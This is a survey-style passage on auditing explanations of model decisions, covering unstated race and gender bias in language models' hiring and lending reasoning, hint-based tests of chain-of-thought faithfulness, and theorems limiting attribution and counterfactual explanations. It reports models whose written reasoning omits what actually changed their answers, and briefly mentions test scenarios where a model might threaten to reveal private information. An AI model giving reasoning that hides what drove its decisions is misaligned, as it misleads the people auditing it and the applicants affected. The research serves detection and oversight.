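If the averages along u are 2 for one group and 4 for the other, the edit sets every applicant's value along u to 3 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The researchers derived u from separate prompts that signalled race through names or stated it outright, yet the edit also greatly reduced the college gap. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race, though u could also include traits they associate with race.

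### Whether the reasoning mentions the name

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not reveal the influence of an applicant's name. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, in conditions where the interview rates clearly differed, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had flipped with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either there.

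Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unstated biases. One language model suggests attributes that might influence decisions, and a program adds each attribute to some versions of an application and removes it from others. A further check discards edits that also change something else. The program reports an unstated bias if the attribute significantly shifts the tested model's decisions and that model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

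On 1,336 hiring cases, the program found that several of the seven models had unstated preferences of about 3 to 5 percentage points for women and for Black applicants. It also found influences that no one had specified in advance. For example, QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 percentage points and usually did not give this as a reason. The other six models cited Spanish too often for the preference to count as unstated.

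In a lending example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, the model treated a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one version of the applicant, but said that good credit outweighed the same ratio for the other. Someone reading either explanation alone would have had no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

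### Planting a hint

With real résumés, an auditor doesn't know in advance what influenced the model. Turpin, Michael and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by adding an influence themselves. In tests of this kind, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the hint makes the model switch to B and its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer.

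Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that the problem persists in reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that these models acknowledge hints considerably more often than other models do, but it covers only one kind of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on standard test questions with no planted hints.

In October 2026, Im, Oldfield and colleagues, in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, had two small models judge whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong. In half the prompts, the user suggested that the writer was at fault. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma 4 E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The researchers ran a keyword search on 500 responses from each model to prompts with the suggestion,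 and found 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that acknowledged it. The search may have missed some.

These figures (0.8% and 22.6%) don't show that the models concealed the suggestion's influence in all the other responses, because the suggestion may have made no difference to some of those answers. To account for this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, asked a model each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. They kept only the 40 questions for which the hint raised the share of responses giving the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points.

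Hints are also an unusually simple kind of influence. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved a model's results by 35 percentage points in tests with hints but by only 2 points on a broader set of questions.

### Restarting the reasoning from a chosen sentence

The reasoning itself can also be changed, to see which parts of it affect the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the effect of a sentence as follows:

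1. Keep the reasoning up to and including the sentence, have the model continue from there 100 times and record the answers.
2. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence and have the model continue 100 times from that point, so that it writes a new sentence each time.
3. Discard the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the answers from the remaining runs with those from step 1.

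The importance of sentence S is

D[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

p(A) is the distribution of answers with S in place, and p(A′ | T ≉ S) is the distribution when a sentence T with a different meaning replaces S. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

Suppose a hiring model writes "This candidate is overqualified" and then offers an interview in 20 of 100 continuations. When it restarts before that sentence, it makes the same point again in 60 runs, with the same 20% interview rate. In the other 40 runs it says something else, and the interview rate is 50%. The importance is

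0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.22

Without step 3, the interview rate after restarting would be 32% and the importance only 0.04. The divergence doesn't give the direction of the effect, but the interview rates show that the sentence counted against the candidate.

Bogdan and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems. In one, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In the 13th sentence, the model wrote that it would convert the number to decimal, and the share of correct answers rose sharply at that point. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, did not detect this sentence's importance because the necessary calculations came later.

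A sentence in the reasoning can seem unimportant because the model makes the same point later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the point no longer appears anywhere in the reasoning. In scenarios where a model might threaten to reveal private information, they also found that sentences written by hand or copied from other contexts had little effect on its behavior, while replacements the model produced at that point in its own reasoning had much larger effects. An auditor who inserts her own sentences may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning matters.

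The same researchers applied resampling to hiring, using Karvonen and Marks's prompts and a small model, Qwen3-8B. They chose eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied and generated 500 chains of reasoning for each résumé under each name. They then grouped similar sentences and measured how much each group changed the chance of an interview. Saying that the candidate's previous job was more senior lowered that chance, as did mentioning skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish.

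Sentences that helped a candidate appeared somewhat more often for Black women than for White men (a correlation of 0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The name may therefore act largely through the strengths and weaknesses that the model mentions. The regression is weaker evidence than the resampling results, because it can't rule out that one decision was already more likely before the model wrote the sentences.

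Hints seem to work in a similar way. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a hint had influenced but that never mentioned the hint, and pasted it into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. An auditor looking for a single false statement in the reasoning may find none, because the hint has slightly biased many steps.

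### Imitating a changed prompt inside the model

Im and colleagues looked for where inside a model a change in the prompt has its effect. Freely written responses are hard to compare because their wording varies between runs, so the researchers fixed one response and ran the model on it after both versions of the prompt. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word or word fragment.

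They then trained a small network, the edit module, to make the model behave under one prompt as it would under the other. In the middle of the model, the module adds an edit z to the activation h at each position, giving h′ = h + z. Training reduces the divergence between the edited model's probabilities and those under the other prompt. The measure of success is

recovery = 1 − (divergence with the edits) / (divergence without them)

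If the edits reduce the divergence from 0.10 to 0.06, for example, recovery is 40%. For the DeepSeek model, the module achieved 47.8% recovery. A module trained to reproduce the other prompt's activations, rather than its probabilities, achieved only 20.4%. For Gemma, that version left the probabilities further from the target than they were without any edit, even though it made the activations more similar to the other prompt's.

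To find out which edits mattered, Im and colleagues scored each one with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline. They checked the scores by removing one edit at a time and rerunning the rest of the model. In each response, they tested the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones. The median rank correlation between an edit's score and the effect of removing it was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Scoring edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53. The gradient scores are useful for choosing which edits to test, but too inaccurate to replace testing. Mixing the highest-scoring edits with random ones also probably makes the scores look more accurate than they would on a set of similar edits.

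High scores often fell on line breaks, indentation, punctuation and the words of the question, rather than on words that expressed the reasoning. The module might have produced the change in a way the original model does not, so the researchers also tested these positions in the original model by copying activations from the run with one prompt into the run with the other. This recovered 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, several times as much as copying the same number of random positions. These positions carry part of the suggestion's influence, but most of it remains unexplained, and the experiment covered only one kind of suggestion.

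Methods that only read activations have done less well. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a conversation and asked it to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. The agent could use one of three tools that describe a model's activations in words or as a list of features. It predicted no better with any of the tools than from the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behavior, but when the edit did change the behavior, one tool's descriptions identified the detail as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

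## What can be proved about inferring behaviour from local explanations

An explanation may mislead in an experiment only because of the particular model or dataset. A theorem can show whether the problem would remain with a better model and a more careful auditor. Several theorems cover local explanations, which describe how a model behaves around a single case. What they rule out depends on how complicated the model might be and on what the auditor can see.

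### Two banks with the same attribution

An attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

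Even under these conditions, two models can have identical attributions and respond in opposite ways to the same change. Suppose two banks compute a score of f(income) − debt and refuse anyone whose score is negative. At Bank A, f(income) is income. At Bank B, it is 3 × income up to an income of 0.5, and 2 − income above that.

An applicant has an income of 1 and a debt of 1.2. At both banks f(1) = 1, so she scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and both refuse her. The baseline is the average applicant, who has an income of 0 and a debt of 0 and scores 0 at both banks. Any complete and linear method must therefore attribute f(1) − f(0) = 1 to her income and −1.2 to her debt at both banks.

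| Her income | Score at Bank A | Score at Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.5 | **+0.1** |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1.3 | **+0.1** | −0.5 |

The applicant would get the loan at Bank A if she earned more, and at Bank B if she earned less. Bank B's rule is strange, but a network with a couple of ReLU units can produce it.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour near the case and any number, some model has that behaviour and receives that number as its attribution. They score a test for the behaviour by its worst-case chance of being right about models that have it and its worst-case chance of being right about models that don't. For any test that uses only the attribution, these two chances add up to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin.

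The theorem has two main assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the auditor is asking about, and the model must come from a class that contains piecewise linear functions with a few pieces, as the class of ReLU networks does. If the auditor knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply, and they can tell from the attribution how the model responds.

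A worst-case result might matter little in practice if training rarely produced models like Bank B's, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two related methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

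The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the plain gradient isn't complete. The gradient with respect to income is +1 at Bank A and −1 at Bank B, which correctly distinguishes the two. Where a gradient exists, it is reliable for small enough changes, but the auditor can't determine from the gradient how small they must be.

### What direct queries cost

The theorem applies only to people who see the attribution and nothing else. An auditor can tell the two banks apart with one query by resubmitting the application with an income of 1.3.

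Broader questions take more queries. Suppose she wants to know whether any increase of up to 0.05 in a feature raises the output by at least 0.01, and she knows that the output changes by at most 1 per unit of the feature. If some increase raises the output by 0.01, every increase less than 0.01 away on either side must also raise it slightly. That stretch covers 40% of the range, so a random query has a 40% chance of landing in it, and five independent queries have a 92% chance of landing there at least once.

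If ten features can change together, the chance per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, so she needs about 22,000 queries for a 90% chance. With twenty features she needs about 200 million. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of choosing the queries does much better in the worst case. Their formula also leaves out the case where the peak is in a corner of the range. Only half of each stretch then lies inside the range, and ten features would take about a thousand times as many queries.

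### What a gradient or a counterfactual rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how many models an explanation excludes. The auditor starts with all the models she considers possible that match the output she has seen, then discards those that don't fit the explanation. The explanation is informative if, for some random samples of people, the remaining models can divide the sample into approvals and refusals in fewer ways than the original set could.

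Gradients fail this test if the model could be any differentiable function. Suppose the applicant's score is −0.2 and its gradient for income is 1. As income increases, the score may begin to rise at that rate but turn downwards almost immediately, so the gradient doesn't determine the decision on any other application. Suppose the bank also guarantees that the gradient changes by at most 1 per unit of income. Raising income by t must then raise the score by at least t − t²/2. If t = 0.3, the score rises by at least 0.255, to at least 0.055, and she gets the loan.

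A counterfactual from an ordinary search has the same weakness. It establishes the decision at only one point, and the model might refuse nearly everyone around that point. If the bank also states that the score there is 0.5 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, then everyone within 0.25 of the counterfactual gets the loan too. Even without such a bound, a counterfactual that is provably the closest, such as one from PICE, guarantees that every application nearer to the original gets the original decision.

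Günther and colleagues prove that these explanations are informative if there are limits on how fast the output can change or how sharply it can curve. Without such limits, their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't help.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, which has several of the same authors, turns this into a practical proposal. The lender would have to provide a card stating the range over which its advice holds. In the example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses an applicant without savings, and the lender advises saving 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that any larger amount would also do, provided that the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. Anyone can read these guarantees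 off the branches of a decision tree, but a neural network has no such branches, and proving the same statements about one can be very hard.

### Checking explanations without choosing the queries

A company might also make up its explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* whether customers could detect this by pooling the decisions and explanations they received. Each explanation consists of a region around the customer and a simple rule that should match the model there, for example "the model refuses everyone with an income below 1 and a debt above 2". The customers want to estimate the share of explanations whose rule disagrees with the model too often inside its region.

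Customers can test a rule only on people who fall inside its region. If a region covers one person in 1,000 and 5,000 customers pool their results, they have about five people to test the rule on.

Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region and ε the error that the customers will tolerate in their estimate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any method of auditing, some model and set of explanations will defeat it at least a third of the time if the number of customers is below

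c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, this grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, so regions a tenth of the size require about ten times as many customers. The proof assumes that the data include at least one continuous feature, such as income. The same paper describes a method that succeeds with a number of customers that also grows in proportion to 1/λ, so the size of the regions is what mainly decides whether such an audit is possible.

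The region an explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of inputs d grows. In the paper's example, the data lie on three closely nested spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation made of a ball and a linear rule is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. This limit is a third of the population with two inputs, one person in 19,683 with ten, and about one in 1.2 billion with twenty.

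Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that customers can never verify such explanations in complex settings with many inputs, and that only an auditor with more access to the model could. For this check, being able to submit her own applications would give the auditor enough access. She could invent realistic applicants within a region, and testing about 400 of them would estimate the rule's error rate there to within 5 percentage points, however small the region.

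The bound doesn't apply to SHAP, because SHAP doesn't define a region. It also doesn't apply to the bare claim that a counterfactual would have flipped the decision, because that claim concerns one point and can be tested with one query.

### How hard it is to find the smallest change

Proving that no smaller change would have worked is a separate problem. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, examined how the computation this requires grows with the size of the model. For models with yes-or-no inputs, they asked whether changing at most k inputs can flip a decision.

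For a single unit like the one in the toy loan model, the answer is easy to compute. A program ranks the inputs by how far changing each one would move the score towards the other decision, changes the top k and checks whether the decision changes. For a decision tree, it can work upwards from the leaves. For a network with hidden layers, the problem is NP-complete. A method that solved it for every network in polynomial time, meaning that the time grew no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, could also be used to solve many other problems that have no known polynomial-time method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

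A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a lender accepts four documents, A, B, C and D, and requires at least one from each of the pairs A–B, A–C, A–D and B–C. A network can check each pair with one unit that computes

ReLU(1 − u − v)

where u and v are 1 for a document that the applicant has supplied and 0 for one that is missing. The unit outputs 1 if both documents are missing and 0 otherwise, and the lender approves the application if the outputs add up to 0. An applicant who has supplied nothing fails all four checks. No single document would be enough, but A with B would be, and so would A with C.

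Finding the smallest sufficient set of documents is the vertex cover problem, a classic NP-complete problem on which Barceló and colleagues base their proof. Anyone can solve it by hand for four documents, but with 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets.

The same paper compares other questions an auditor might ask. In the table, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time, and the other entries name classes of problems with no known polynomial-time method.

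| Question | Decision tree | Single unit | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs flip the decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Do any k inputs guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many possible applicants with these inputs would the model approve? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

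A lender has to answer a question like the one in the second row before it can guarantee, on an explanation card, that housing makes no difference to the decision. The last row shows that even a single unit can be hard to analyse, although anyone can read its weights.

These results describe the hardest cases, and Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that such an analysis may not reflect how difficult a model is in practice. The document example is manageable if the auditor cares only about small changes. With 100 documents, there are 166,750 ways to add one, two or three, and a computer can test them all, but there are about 17 trillion ways to add exactly ten. Testing every small change will often be enough, since people find a change to one or two facts easier to understand. The difficulty is more serious when many inputs can change at once or when the inputs are continuous. PICE needed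 about a minute for a network with only 21 hidden units.

Most search methods avoid the problem by not guaranteeing that the change they find is the smallest. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, prove that under certain assumptions counterfactuals are also hard to approximate, so even guaranteeing a change at most twice the smallest possible may be impractical. A law that required lenders to state the smallest change, or one close to it, might therefore require something they cannot compute for some models. It could more safely require a valid change and a description of the search.

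### Explanations from an interested party

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations cannot settle a dispute if the party providing them has an interest in the outcome. For example, a bank that has refused a loan usually wants the refusal to stand. The bank chooses the model, the explanation algorithm and the algorithm's settings, and for methods such as SHAP, the group of people to compare the applicant with. None of these choices has a single correct answer, so the bank can pick a combination that suits it, and a court would struggle to say what the bank did wrong.

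In their experiments on German credit data with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one type of model also worked for another type with similar accuracy. On breast-cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with about the same accuracy had none. In a toy example, changing only the comparison group for SHAP moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

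Some of this freedom is unavoidable. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that no counterfactual method can satisfy certain combinations of requirements, so even a neutral expert would have to choose between them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves something similar about rankings of features, with a proof checked in the proof language Lean. For the two equally accurate loan models that rely on income and on savings, which rise and fall together, a faithful ranking puts income first for one model and savings first for the other. A stable ranking is the same for both models, and a complete ranking has no ties, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. An auditor of one particular model should give up stability.

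Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner must be able to query the model even to confirm that an explanation is related to it at all. An examiner who can query the model can test it for discrimination directly and doesn't need the bank's explanations. Bordt and colleagues make an exception for cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, where nobody gains from a misleading explanation.

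The best reply comes from cryptography. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the bank publishes a commitment to its model, which hides the model but prevents the bank from swapping it later. With each explanation, the bank supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it correctly ran a previously fixed explanation algorithm on the committed model, without revealing the model. The applicant can therefore check where the explanation came from without querying the model, which Bordt and colleagues had assumed to be impossible.

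The bank could still choose a convenient algorithm beforehand, unless a regulator chose the algorithm. A valid proof also wouldn't help against a model designed to mislead, like the ones Slack and colleagues built.

Explanations can help even when the examiner can query the model, because direct tests work best when the examiner knows what to test, and a truthful explanation can narrow the search. In the toy loan model, one truthful gradient gives both weights. In experiments, *XAudit* (2022) found that explanations greatly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst-case bounds were much less favourable.

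An explanation that counts against the bank, such as a counterfactual that changes only the applicant's race, also deserves weight even though an interested party chose it.
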